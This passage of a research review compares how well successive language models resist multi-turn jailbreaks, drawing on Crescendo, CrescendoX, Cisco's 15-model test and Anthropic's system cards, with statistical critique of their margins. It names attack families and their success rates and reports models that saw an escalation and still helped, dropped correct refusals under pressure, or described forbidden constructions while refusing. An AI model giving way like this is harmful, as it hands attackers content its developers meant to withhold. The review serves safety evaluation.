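| MultiBreak, judged by Llama Guard | 74.8% | 67.7% |
| MultiBreak, judged by GPT-4o mini | 80.4% | 69.6% |

The human jailbreaks had worked on hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, and no one adapted them to the new targets. By either judge's count, a large share still worked on these 2025 models on the first try. MultiBreak's own conversations did better, partly because the set includes only conversations that had already succeeded on the models used to build it. With ten tries, MultiBreak's conversations succeeded 88% to 93% of the time on the two closed models.

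The figures are more reliable for some target models than for others. In a sample of MultiBreak conversations, human reviewers agreed with the GPT judge on 91% of verdicts for GPT-4.1 mini and 89% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but on only 13% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The results for the two closed models are therefore fairly credible, though both are small and inexpensive, and neither was its developer's strongest at the time.

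*ADVERSA* (2026) tests newer flagship models, but in only five conversations each. The attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in two conversations, both on the opening message, and against GPT-5.2 in one, on the second message. Two successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%, so these results provide almost no evidence about how these models rank.

### A patch or general resistance?

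If a published attack succeeds less often on a newer model, the drop may only reflect training against that attack. It therefore helps to test both the older and newer models with several attacks, and then with one created after the newer model's training.

Zhang and colleagues did both with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Under tight limits, and with a success counted only when three judges agreed, Crescendo's success rate fell from 67.3% on GPT-4o to 18.3% on GPT-5. The other four attacks also lost between 45% and 75% of their success rates. X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and revise the attack, was the second strongest against GPT-4o and fell from 59.8% to 25.2%. A patch for Crescendo alone would not explain these drops. But all five attacks were public before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the company could have trained against each of them.

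The researchers then combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising and restarting, and tested the result, CrescendoX, with a single judge. It succeeded on GPT-5 38.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo, so some of GPT-5's apparent resistance had depended on the form of the attack. On GPT-4o, CrescendoX reached 84.3%, compared with 78.6% for Crescendo. GPT-5 kept most of its advantage, with the gap between the two models narrowing from 53 points to 46. This is the best evidence in these studies for a general improvement. However, CrescendoX still uses parts of existing attacks, and Zhang and colleagues note that results for closed models may include the effect of safeguards outside the model, such as GPT-5's safety classifiers.

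Not all new models showed this improvement. In the same test, Crescendo succeeded on 62.9% of goals against Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, close to its rate against Llama 3 70B, released in 2024.

Tests with a wider range of attacks show that a model can resist some well and others poorly. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks, only five of them multi-turn, into working code and ran them all on ten models with the same requests and judge. The average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. But on GPT-5.1, six of the attacks never succeeded, while the most effective succeeded 94% of the time. An attack's age did not reliably predict whether it would work, as a multi-turn attack from October 2024 still succeeded 78% of the time. GPT-OSS 120B had a lower average of 9.1%, yet one attack reached 82%, and TEMPEST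 succeeded on 73% of Young's requests to the same model.

Nihal and colleagues produced this kind of unevenness on purpose. They trained three small open models to resist one style of conversation, then attacked them with other styles. Every defence they tried worked better against the style it targeted. Fine-tuning was the most specialized, reducing attack success by 15 to 32 points more for that style than for the rest. A developer who trained on Crescendo conversations could therefore report a much lower Crescendo success rate while the rates for other attacks fell less.

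The attack in *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) uses a prepared multi-turn conversation followed by a new session instead of gradual escalation. He and Li tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after disclosing it, so a low success rate in that test would not by itself be evidence of general resistance.

Resistance to a known method can also fall in a later model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three Claude models under the same two families of attack, one using persuasion and the other a tree search for a working prompt. Neither family relies on gradual escalation. Across both families, attacks succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on the newer Fable 5, but in 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the latest of the three. Most of the increase came from single persuasive messages with no follow-up, which worked 0.42% of the time on Fable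 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

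## Cisco's test of 15 closed models, May 2026

Few studies have repeated the same multi-turn attacks on closed models from several leading developers. Conley and Chang, researchers at the networking and security company Cisco, did so with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and published the results in May 2026. The 15 include four pairs in which one model succeeded the other in the same product line. Conley and Chang don't compare the older and newer model in each pair, but readers can do so from their figures.

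### How Cisco ran the test

Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in all. The multi-turn test comprised 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. Conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average, and the multi-turn ASR is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 11.16% of attacks succeeded. About 43% of its conversations would contain at least one success if the attacks were independent, but only 11% would if the attacks in each conversation always succeeded or failed together.

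Conley and Chang tested the models without adding the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. They call this "base-model behavior", a term other researchers usually use for models before any safety training. These models all had their developers' normal refusal training. Some may also have had a content filter. When Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley announced Cisco's public leaderboard of model security, they warned that certain cloud providers apply filters that customers can't switch off.

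Cisco's team picked the prompts partly for breadth and partly for their high success rate, so the results do not estimate how often attacks work in ordinary use. The goals also vary in seriousness. Besides murder and bomb threats, the categories include forest exploitation, branded content and extracting a model's hidden instructions.

The judging is harder to assess because Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing evaluation process without rechecking them, and their report doesn't cover the mix of human and automated judging. Success rates depend heavily on the judge, so Cisco's absolute rates are hard to compare with anyone else's. Comparisons among the models Cisco tested are safer, provided the judge makes similar errors on every model.

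Cisco has a commercial interest in the findings, because distrust of models without added protection helps it sell AI Defense, a product that attacks customers' AI systems to find weaknesses and places guardrails around them. In its own summary of the study, Cisco argues that if no model can withstand persistent attack alone, protection has to come from outside the model, and it names AI Defense as one use for the results. Six months later, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that the product would use an Anthropic model to devise attacks, which gives Cisco a business link with one of the developers it ranked. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but an independent repeat of the study would be useful.

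### The results

| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 2–27% | 12.18% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 2–28% | 12.61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19–3.64% | 12.97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 2.19–3.64% | 13.36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19–3.64% | 13.53% |
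| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 3.64% | 16.20% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.15% | 88.30% |

Where the table has a range, the true rate lies within it. All the Claude models fall between 2.19% and 3.64% on single-turn prompts, and the single-turn rates for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano are within 15 points of their multi-turn rates. The exact figure for Opus 4.6 appears in CSO Online's *AI models more vulnerable than claimed when faced with iterative attacks* (2026).

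The two tests rank the models differently. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate but the fourth-highest single-turn rate. Gemini 3 Pro had a much lower single-turn rate than Nova 2 Lite, but its multi-turn rate was more than nine times as high as Nova 2 Lite's. GPT-5.4 was among the most resistant models in the single-turn test, but its multi-turn rate was nine times its single-turn rate. Zhang and colleagues, using different goals and a different judge, also found Gemini 3 Pro far easier to break than a GPT-5 model, which supports part of the multi-turn ranking.

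Cisco's leaderboard gives equal weight to single-turn and multi-turn resistance, so a model can score well despite being weak against multi-turn attacks. Under that formula, the May figures would give GPT-5.4 a score of 86%, which Cisco labels excellent, although about one in four multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. Nova 2 Lite would score lower, at 79%, even though it resisted multi-turn attacks better.

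### Why the two rankings differ

The single-turn and multi-turn results differ partly because the tests use different attacks. A single-turn attack has to fit into one message, while multi-turn attacks build context and respond to refusals. The most successful single-turn technique, which Cisco calls Imposter AI, worked 37.50% of the time, followed by light paraphrasing at 29.21% and prompts that imitate system instructions at 27.69%. A model can be weak against impersonation and strong against persuasion, or the reverse. Conley and Chang don't describe matching the requests between the two tests, so the difference between a model's two rates reflects both the extra turns and the different requests.

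*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) separated the two effects by presenting the same attacks in both formats. The average success rates were close, at 21.0% for single-turn and 24.1% for multi-turn, but the results varied by model. With Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single prompt. With GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single prompt and none only over several turns. The format alone can therefore make one model look weaker and another stronger. GPT-3.5's pattern resembles that of Amazon's three Nova models, which all had much lower rates in Cisco's multi-turn test. One possible reason is that a model has more chances to refuse or lose track of the context in a longer conversation.

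In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a more recent study of open models, rankings changed even more between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. DeepSeek-R1 resisted all 100 single-turn attacks, but 75.7% of attacks succeeded when the task was split over several messages, even with a monitor following the sequence. OLMo 3.1 also resisted every single-turn attack, but only 5.0% of the split attacks succeeded against it. Splitting a task is not the same as gradual escalation, but these results confirm that models with perfect single-turn scores can differ widely under multi-turn attacks.

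Conley and Chang propose a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. The rule would flag eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, the most resistant in conversation. Opus 4.6 would pass, although its multi-turn rate is twice that of Nova 2 Lite. The gap indicates how misleading a single-turn score would be, not how exposed the model is.

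### Newer models against their predecessors

Conley and Chang calculate an approximate 95% margin for each rate, to allow for chance in a limited number of attacks. The standard formula is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of attempts. It reproduces their 2.11-point margin for Nova Lite's single-turn rate. The multi-turn margins below are calculated as if Cisco had divided its attacks evenly, with 466 per model. The true counts must vary slightly, since no whole number of successes out of 466 gives 16.20%, but a few attacks more or less would barely change the margins.

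| Older and newer model | Change in multi-turn ASR | Margin if attacks are independent | Margin if attacks in a conversation move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | +5.0 points | ±4.4 | ±9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | +0.4 points | ±4.3 | ±9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | +1.2 points | ±5.5 | ±12.0 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −21.0 points | ±4.8 | ±10.5 |

For the Opus pair, the formula gives 11.16% ± 2.86 and 16.20% ± 3.35. The 5.0-point increase is slightly larger than the margin for the difference, which is √(2.86² + 3.35²), or 4.4 points. Taken at face value, Opus 4.6 was easier to lead astray than its predecessor, by 0.6 to 9.4 points.

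That conclusion assumes the attacks are independent, which they may not be. Most combinations of a model and a subject category contain five attacks, close to the average of 4.8 per conversation, so the attacks in a conversation may well share a subject. Their outcomes would then tend to be similar, since a model may resist attacks on some subjects better than on others. In the extreme case, where all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together, the 466 attacks provide only as much information as 97 independent ones. The margin of error then grows by a factor of √4.8, to 9.6 points, nearly twice the observed difference.

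The result would fail even if the attacks were much less correlated than that. If ρ is the correlation between attacks in the same conversation, from 0 for independence to 1 for perfect agreement, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 3.8ρ). The difference between the two Opus models is smaller than the margin once ρ exceeds about 0.08. Some correlation is likely if each conversation keeps to one subject, because success rates varied widely by subject. Across all 15 models, attacks succeeded 61.33% of the time in the murder category and 3.70% of the time for bomb threats. Both Opus models faced the same prompt bank, so comparing them goal by goal could narrow the margin, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to do this.

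Opus 4.6 also did worse on the single-turn test. It gave in to 3.64% of those prompts and Opus 4.5 to 2.19%, a difference of 1.5 points with a margin of error of 1.0. A small decline in resistance from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is therefore plausible but uncertain, and a substantial improvement is unlikely.

By contrast, the single-turn rate for OpenAI's models fell from 4.74% to 2.74% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, more than the margin of 1.2 points, while the multi-turn rate stayed about the same. Judged by single-turn scores alone, the newer model would have looked safer, which is one reason Conley and Chang distrust such scores. They also cite an analysis that links many of these scores to general capability. For both the GPT and Sonnet pairs, though, the margins are wide enough that a moderate change in either direction could have gone undetected.

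Only the Nova pair changed by more than the margin under every assumption. Its single-turn rate also fell, from 63.61% to 34.05%. Nova Lite dates from December 2024 and Nova 2 Lite from a year later, while the other pairs are only months apart. Amazon also had more room to improve, since Nova Lite had a higher multi-turn rate than any of the older models in the other pairs. Conley and Chang do not report how often the models refuse harmless requests, so some of Nova 2 Lite's low rate could come from excessive caution. A provider's filter could also have contributed.

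Settings could also distort these comparisons. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a 45-point drop in its multi-turn rate, more than twice the change between the Nova models. Conley and Chang specify a reasoning setting only for Grok. They describe the study as a snapshot and warn that the order of models could change with another run, more attacks or a model update. The study includes no models from the GPT-4 era and none as recent as Fable 5, so it compares generations only over a short period between the two.

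### Gradual escalation compared with other strategies

Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five families. Role-play and personas succeeded most often, at 29.89%, and Crescendo-style escalation least often, at 20.04%. The other three families, which create ambiguity, reframe a refusal, or break a request into pieces and reassemble it, fell in between. If each family had about 1,400 attacks, the ten-point gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to attribute to chance.

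The Crescendo average also overstates the danger for most of the models. In every attack family, the gap between the most and least exposed models was at least 79.51 points, so at least 79.51% of Crescendo attacks succeeded against at least one model. If each model faced the same number of attacks, the average success rate against the other 14 was at most about 16%.

This could mean that developers had learned to defend against Crescendo, which was two years old and well known by then, or that Cisco's version of the attack was weak. Cisco's version is hard to judge because Conley and Chang don't say which model wrote the messages or how many turns and retries were allowed. Russinovich and colleagues reported a higher rate on GPT-4, but they used different tasks and a different judge, so comparing the two results would not measure progress since 2024.

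The comparisons between generations combine all the attack strategies, and if the families were of similar size, only about a fifth of each model's multi-turn attacks were classed as incremental escalation. Opus 4.6 could therefore have become weaker against personas but not against escalation, or the reverse. The sample is too small to settle this. Each model faced roughly 93 attacks per family, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points at Opus 4.5's overall rate. Two successive models with rates near that level would have to differ by about 9 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish success rates by strategy with each new model, but detecting modest changes would take considerably more attacks than Cisco ran.

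Figures for one model on one subject are even less reliable because each comes from five attacks, so a single extra success moves the rate by 20 percentage points. Conley and Chang advise readers to use these figures only to choose what to test next.

### GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions

Multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 (24.68%) as against the two smaller models released under the same name, Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%). The differences of 12.5 and 12.1 points exceed even the 10.8-point margin of error that would apply if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together.

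The smaller models may simply have failed to follow the attacks, as some of *JailMeter*'s targets did. That explanation fits Nano, the smallest and cheapest of the three, better than Mini. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4 mini and nano*, Mini approaches the full model on several evaluations, including a difficult programming test. The full model might also be better at adopting an attacker's framing and keeping to it over a long exchange. Differences in safety training or reasoning settings would produce the same result, and Cisco's test can't distinguish these causes.

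The other families do not show this pattern. Among the Claude 4.5 models, the largest, Opus, had the lowest multi-turn rate at 11.16%, followed by Sonnet at 12.97% and the smallest, Haiku, at 13.53%. Amazon's smaller Nova Micro had a slightly higher rate than Nova Lite, at 30.85% against 28.87%. These differences are all within the margins of error. GPT-5.4 is therefore one clear case of a larger model resisting less, but the other results don't suggest that larger models generally do.

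### Cisco's tests of open models and later work

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley et al., November 2025) tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, multi-turn attacks succeeded from 25.86% of the time on Google's model to 92.78% on Mistral's, two to ten times the single-turn rates. Ten of the 15 closed models in the 2026 study had lower multi-turn rates than Google's model, the most resistant open one, but Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning was nearly as vulnerable as Mistral's.

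The comparison somewhat favors closed models, since a provider's filter may protect them. The most resistant open model was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with only one billion parameters, and it may have been too limited to give many answers that counted as harmful. Young's attack succeeded on every request to the 12-billion-parameter version.

Cisco concludes from the two studies that multi-turn vulnerability is a structural property of current models, both open and closed. Every model failed some multi-turn attacks, but extra turns didn't affect all models the same way, since the three Nova models failed fewer multi-turn attacks than single-turn ones. Cisco also reports that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates tended to be wider for laboratories that publicly emphasise capability than for those that emphasise safety. Its summary doesn't say how it sorted the laboratories, and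 a laboratory's emphasis doesn't explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a gap of 22 points while Mini and Nano stayed within 15.

Another Cisco study, *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models*, tested four versions of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 5 to 8.5 times as often as single-turn ones. The "safeguard" versions, which OpenAI adapted to classify content under a written policy, were easier to attack than the standard ones in some scenarios.

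None of these tests measures how much a finished product's safeguards would help. Chang said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report on a more direct test of gradual escalation. Cisco researchers had steered conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around their restrictions and obtained information about biological weapons within five turns. The article's 88% success rate appears to be the May figure for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, so the July result shows that the method could still work on all three systems, but not how often.

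## Claude's multi-turn results, from Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2

Cisco found the Claude models harder to break in conversation than most, but its sample was too small to distinguish one Claude generation from the next. Anthropic's system cards cover many more Claude models. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 devoted less than a page to multi-turn testing. A year later, the cards included scores for several areas of risk and comments from Anthropic's policy experts, who read the conversations.

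By then, single-message tests barely distinguished the models. Anthropic (2026), which summarises the cards on its Transparency Hub, tested Opus 4.6 on a harder set of single-turn prompts with less explicit bad intent. The model still responded harmlessly to more than 99% of them. Anthropic retired the set three months later because recent models scored at or near the ceiling. Conversations leave more room for failure. On the API without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of risky single messages about suicide and self-harm, but Anthropic judged its behaviour appropriate from start to finish in only 60% of conversations on the subject.

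### What the score covers

The appropriate response rate is a strict measure because a single lapse fails the whole conversation. If a model lapses independently on 2% of its replies, it will get through only 82% (0.98¹⁰) of ten-reply conversations without a lapse. Part of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores would therefore exist even if earlier turns had no effect on the model.

Some of the suites have little to do with escalation. In the self-harm conversations, the experts' complaints include that the model suggested contested substitutes for self-harm, made false promises about the confidentiality of crisis lines, and invited a distressed user to keep coming back. These are serious failures of care, but no one had to manoeuvre the model into them, so a low self-harm score does not mean that a model is easy to lead towards forbidden content.

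The influence-operations suite in the Fable 5.1 card comes much closer to testing gradual escalation. Its simulated users reveal their deceptive intent a little at a time, and many of their requests look like ordinary work, such as debugging code, classifying posts or editing copy. However, Anthropic publishes this suite's scores only in a chart, as it does for violent extremism, biological weapons, and tracking and surveillance. The tables give exact multi-turn figures for child safety, self-harm and elections. Of these, the child safety and election suites come closest to testing escalation.

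### How changes to the test moved the scores

Anthropic has changed some part of the multi-turn tests in at least five cards since April 2026.

| Card | Change to the multi-turn tests |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Separate judges for suicide and self-harm, with closer attention to crisis referrals |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Opus 4.6 replaces Opus 4.1 as both simulated user and judge; a few rubrics recalibrated |
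| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Updated suite on tracking and surveillance |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | New suite on election integrity |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | New suite on influence operations, in which partial help counts as harmful |

The April change coincided with a large drop for one model, Opus 4.6, which scored 82% on self-harm in its own February card and 64% in the Mythos Preview card. The May change affected every area. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 is a noticeably more sophisticated, technically detailed and persuasive simulated user than Opus 4.1, and a more consistent and slightly stricter judge. Two models appear in both the April and May cards, so their scores give some idea of the effect of the May change.

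| Model, without a system prompt | Child safety, April | Child safety, May | Self-harm, April | Self-harm, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 98% | 88% | 94% | 54% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 95% | 76% | 70% |

On the new test, Mythos Preview lost 40 points on self-harm and Sonnet 4.6 lost six. If the test were just harder, both should have lost a similar amount. In April, Mythos Preview led Sonnet 4.6 by 18 points, more than the margin of error for the difference. In May, it trailed by 16, which is within the margin. Which of the two looked safer depended on which model played the user and judged the replies.

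Mythos Preview's score may have fallen because the model handled a clumsy simulated user well and a persuasive one badly, or because it had a habit that only the new judge penalized. Anthropic replaced the user and the judge together, so the published scores don't show how much each change contributed. The size of the drop shows why comparing scores across cards is unsafe. Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the same test, yet comparing its 58% in May with Mythos Preview's 94% in April would suggest that resistance had collapsed.

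Scores since May are easier to compare because Opus 4.6 has remained the simulated user, but by September the models being tested were several releases newer. A real attacker could have used a stronger model by then, so the scores may overstate how well the latest Claude models would resist such an attacker.

### Newer models against older ones

The public summaries of the earliest cards in the series are brief. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, performed "similar or better" in all ten areas of multi-turn testing, but the summary compares Opus 4.5 with itself, evidently by mistake for an earlier model. Anthropic found Mythos Preview comparable to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in every area except self-harm, where it beat Opus 4.6 by 30 points. That was the largest improvement in any of the tables, but Mythos Preview's score on the same test fell by 40 points in May.

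The Opus 4.8 card compares four models released between February and May 2026. All the figures are appropriate response rates, so higher is safer.

| Model | Child safety, API | Child safety, claude.ai | Self-harm, API | Self-harm, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91% ± 4 | 95% ± 4 | 58% ± 14 | 78% ± 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 83% ± 6 | 97% ± 3 | 44% ± 14 | 72% ± 13 |
| Mythos Preview | 88% ± 5 | not offered | 54% ± 14 | not offered |
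| Sonnet 4.6 | 95% ± 3 | 84% ± 6 | 70% ± 13 | 82% ± 11 |

On the API, Opus 4.8 scored eight points higher than Opus 4.7 on child safety. Anthropic describes this as within the margin of error, presumably because the two ranges overlap. Requiring the ranges not to overlap is stricter than the usual test, which compares the difference with its own margin of error. That margin is √(4² + 6²), or 7.2 points, so the gain just exceeds it, though rounding in the published figures could change that result. The 14-point gain on self-harm is well below its margin of about 20 points.

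The stronger evidence for Opus 4.8 is its consistency. It scored higher than Opus 4.7 in every area on the API, and in every area except child safety on claude.ai, although most of the differences were too small to mean much on their own. If there were about ten areas, as in the Opus 4.5 tests, and each result were an independent coin toss, a model with no real advantage would win all of them about once in a thousand tries. But the results are not fully independent, because one model judged every area. A bias in that judge toward Opus 4.8's way of explaining itself would have raised its scores in all of them.

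Part of the improvement may also have been a recovery from a decline in Opus 4.7. Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 4.7 accepted innocent-sounding explanations more readily than Opus 4.6 had. On the API, Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus 4.7 by 12 points on child safety and 26 on self-harm, both more than the margin of error. Sonnet 4.6, an older model from a less capable line, had the highest API score in both areas, but its leads over Opus 4.8 were four points on child safety and 12 on self-harm, which could be due to chance.

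The Fable 5.1 card compares models released from June to September 2026.

| Model | Child safety, API | Child safety, claude.ai | Self-harm, API | Self-harm, claude.ai | Elections, API | Elections, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 84% ± 6 | 100% | 60% ± 14 | 94% ± 7 | 90% ± 5 | 88% ± 6 |
| Opus 5 | 86% ± 4 | 99% ± 2 | 69% ± 9 | 90% ± 9 | 91% ± 4 | 91% ± 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 88% ± 3 | 96% ± 2 | 63% ± 10 | 90% ± 6 | 91% ± 4 | 87% ± 4 |
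| Fable 5 | 88% ± 5 | 98% ± 2 | 58% ± 14 | 100% | 88% ± 6 | 93% ± 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 89% ± 5 | not offered | 54% ± 14 | not offered | 93% ± 5 | not offered |

On these three subjects, the bare models released over the summer were indistinguishable, since no two models in the API columns differ by more than the margin of error for the difference. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they should score the same without a system prompt or production safeguards. Their scores still differ by one, four and five points, which is a direct measure of the noise.

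The newest model did less well in the areas shown only in the chart. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as comparable to Mythos 5 overall, but worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. A user might well approach a harmful request gradually in these areas, so the decline matters more than the flat self-harm scores. The system prompt and Anthropic's production safeguards helped close the gaps.

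Small samples limit what any of these comparisons can detect. The 14-point margin of error on self-harm is about what 50 conversations would give. Anthropic would need about 185 conversations with each model to reduce the margin of error for a difference between two models to 10 points. That figure assumes the conversations are independent, which is doubtful where a suite generates several from one scenario.

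The clearest improvement between two generations of the same model line was on elections. Anthropic introduced its multi-turn election suite with Opus 5, which produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. Haiku 5.5, a small model, followed in October. Anthropic reported that it responded appropriately 99% of the time on the API and 98% on claude.ai, up from 93% and 87% for Haiku 4.5. These were the highest scores of any recent model Anthropic had tested on the suite. Haiku 5.5 refused only 0.33% of legitimate election requests sent as single messages, so general caution doesn't seem to explain the result. Anthropic's smallest current model can therefore outscore its most capable ones on elections, which suggests that resistance in this area depends more on training than on general ability.

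Some areas, such as disordered eating, have no multi-turn score. There, Anthropic relies on experts who read the conversations. They found that Opus 5.5, released in September, gave shorter and warmer replies than Opus 5 and was less likely to introduce numbers, such as an estimated body mass index, that a user might treat as a target.

### Recognising the direction of a conversation

The experts' comments are more informative than the scores about whether a capable model can detect where a conversation is heading. Several recent Claude models could, and when they failed, they had often identified the problem but helped anyway.

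Opus 4.7 noticed users' requests escalating in two separate tests, but refused to continue in only one. In that test, a simulated user began by asking for ordinary advice on a dating profile and moved towards the false credentials of a romance scam. Opus 4.7 helped with the profile, then refused three successive versions of the request for a false identity. On the third, it described how the user's requests had changed since the start. In the other test, on violent extremism framed as creative writing, it pointed out the escalation early but kept writing scenes about the emotional side of recruitment, adding critical framing and disclaimers.

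Anthropic attributes both results to Opus 4.7 giving more weight to how the current message framed a request, which made it better at resisting transparent escalation and worse at resisting a plausible new explanation. This account fits the extremism case well but the romance scam less well, because there the model looked back over the whole conversation. A simpler reading is that recognising an escalation and acting on it are partly separate skills, and that a respectable pretext such as fiction can stop a model from acting on an escalation it has recognised.

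Opus 4.8 relied less on the user's stated reasons. In the extremism tests, it recognised earlier than Opus 4.7 that a conversation was heading towards harm, and it was less likely to accept an innocent reframing. Another simulated user asked for a tool to infer people's religion and ideology from their social media activity, first to assess threats and then for marketing. Opus 4.8 refused the first request, and when the user changed the purpose to marketing, it replied that "A new label on the same artifact isn't a new request" and refused again.

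Opus 4.8 did less well on child safety. Anthropic found that it quickly identified conversations that touched on exploitation, and sometimes named the tactic the user seemed to be using. But in a number of API conversations, it began cautiously and then gave some help once the user offered a harmless reason. In one case, an adult asked about private messaging with a minor, and Opus 4.8 warned against hiding it from her parents. The user then claimed to be the parent. Opus 4.8 accepted this without checking it against the user's earlier messages, which contradicted it, and explained how to switch parental controls on and off. Anthropic considered the information too widely available to be of much use to an offender, but the contradiction was still a good reason to stop.

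Opus 4.8 also withdrew correct refusals in a small number of conversations about influence operations. When the user kept pressing or claimed authority, the model called its earlier caution excessive and then helped. On balance, Anthropic judged it more resistant to this kind of pressure than Opus 4.7. It was also less likely than Opus 4.7 to reverse a refusal when users pushed back in conversations about disordered eating.

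Mythos 5, released less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, came closer to the defence that gradual escalation requires. According to Anthropic, its clearest strength was accounting for the harm its replies could do in combination. When a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question, Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already produced. In the extremism tests, it also accounted for earlier turns when the user suggested starting over.

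Mythos 5.1 was more capable but did not improve on this. Its reviewers reported that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was somewhat more open than Mythos 5 to explanations that made a harmful request seem legitimate, and slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called this an academic or historical exercise. It still refused the most dangerous steps. In one influence test, for example, it helped with a campaign's legitimate messaging but declined to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have disguised who was behind it.

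Other 2026 models showed a similar mix. Sonnet 5 refused clearly harmful requests more firmly than Sonnet 4.6, but in election tests it was sometimes more receptive to a sympathetic explanation, such as a user's claim to be doing authorised security testing. In child safety conversations on the API, Opus 5 sometimes accepted an innocent framing and refused only when the bad intent became clear. How much that matters depends on what it had provided before refusing.

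A refusal can help an attacker who is building on the model's replies. Opus 4.8 tended to explain its refusals at length, and in some cases disclosed more than the explanation needed. Mythos 5.1 made a related mistake in an election test. The user asked several times, in different ways, for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model refused each time, but while refusing, it described how to construct one.

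These reports are credible partly because Anthropic's own staff are describing faults in its products. They are less useful for measuring progress because phrases such as "a number of" and "a small number of" conversations don't give a rate, and the reviewers chose which examples to describe. If Anthropic counted how often each model recognised an escalation and how often it then refused, readers could see whether that gap was closing.

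### The effect of the claude.ai system prompt

The instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer site, claude.ai, raised the appropriate response rate on self-harm by 20 points for Opus 4.8, 28 for Opus 4.7, 34 for Fable 5.1 and 42 for Fable 5. They also reversed the order of the models. On the API, Opus 5 had the highest self-harm score in the September card and Fable 5 one of the lowest, but on claude.ai Fable 5 passed every conversation and Opus 5 scored 90%.

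This is partly because Anthropic wrote the instructions with these failures in mind. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic used the prompt to tell the model to keep replies concise, not to speculate about a user's state of mind, and not to present itself as always available. These instructions addressed problems that reviewers had found. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic added language to stop the model from describing self-harm as an effective way to cope. This is a sensible way to protect users, but it means the claude.ai score may partly reflect how well the prompt fits the test. Users whose approach the experts had not anticipated might benefit less.

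The prompt did not always help. It made no clear difference to election scores in the Fable 5.1 card, where changes ranged from a four-point fall for Sonnet 5 to a five-point rise for Fable 5. On child safety, Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% without the prompt and 84% with it, a drop larger than the 6.7-point margin. Anthropic offers no explanation. If the drop is real, instructions that help one model can worsen another's results, and developers would need to retest the prompt with each release.

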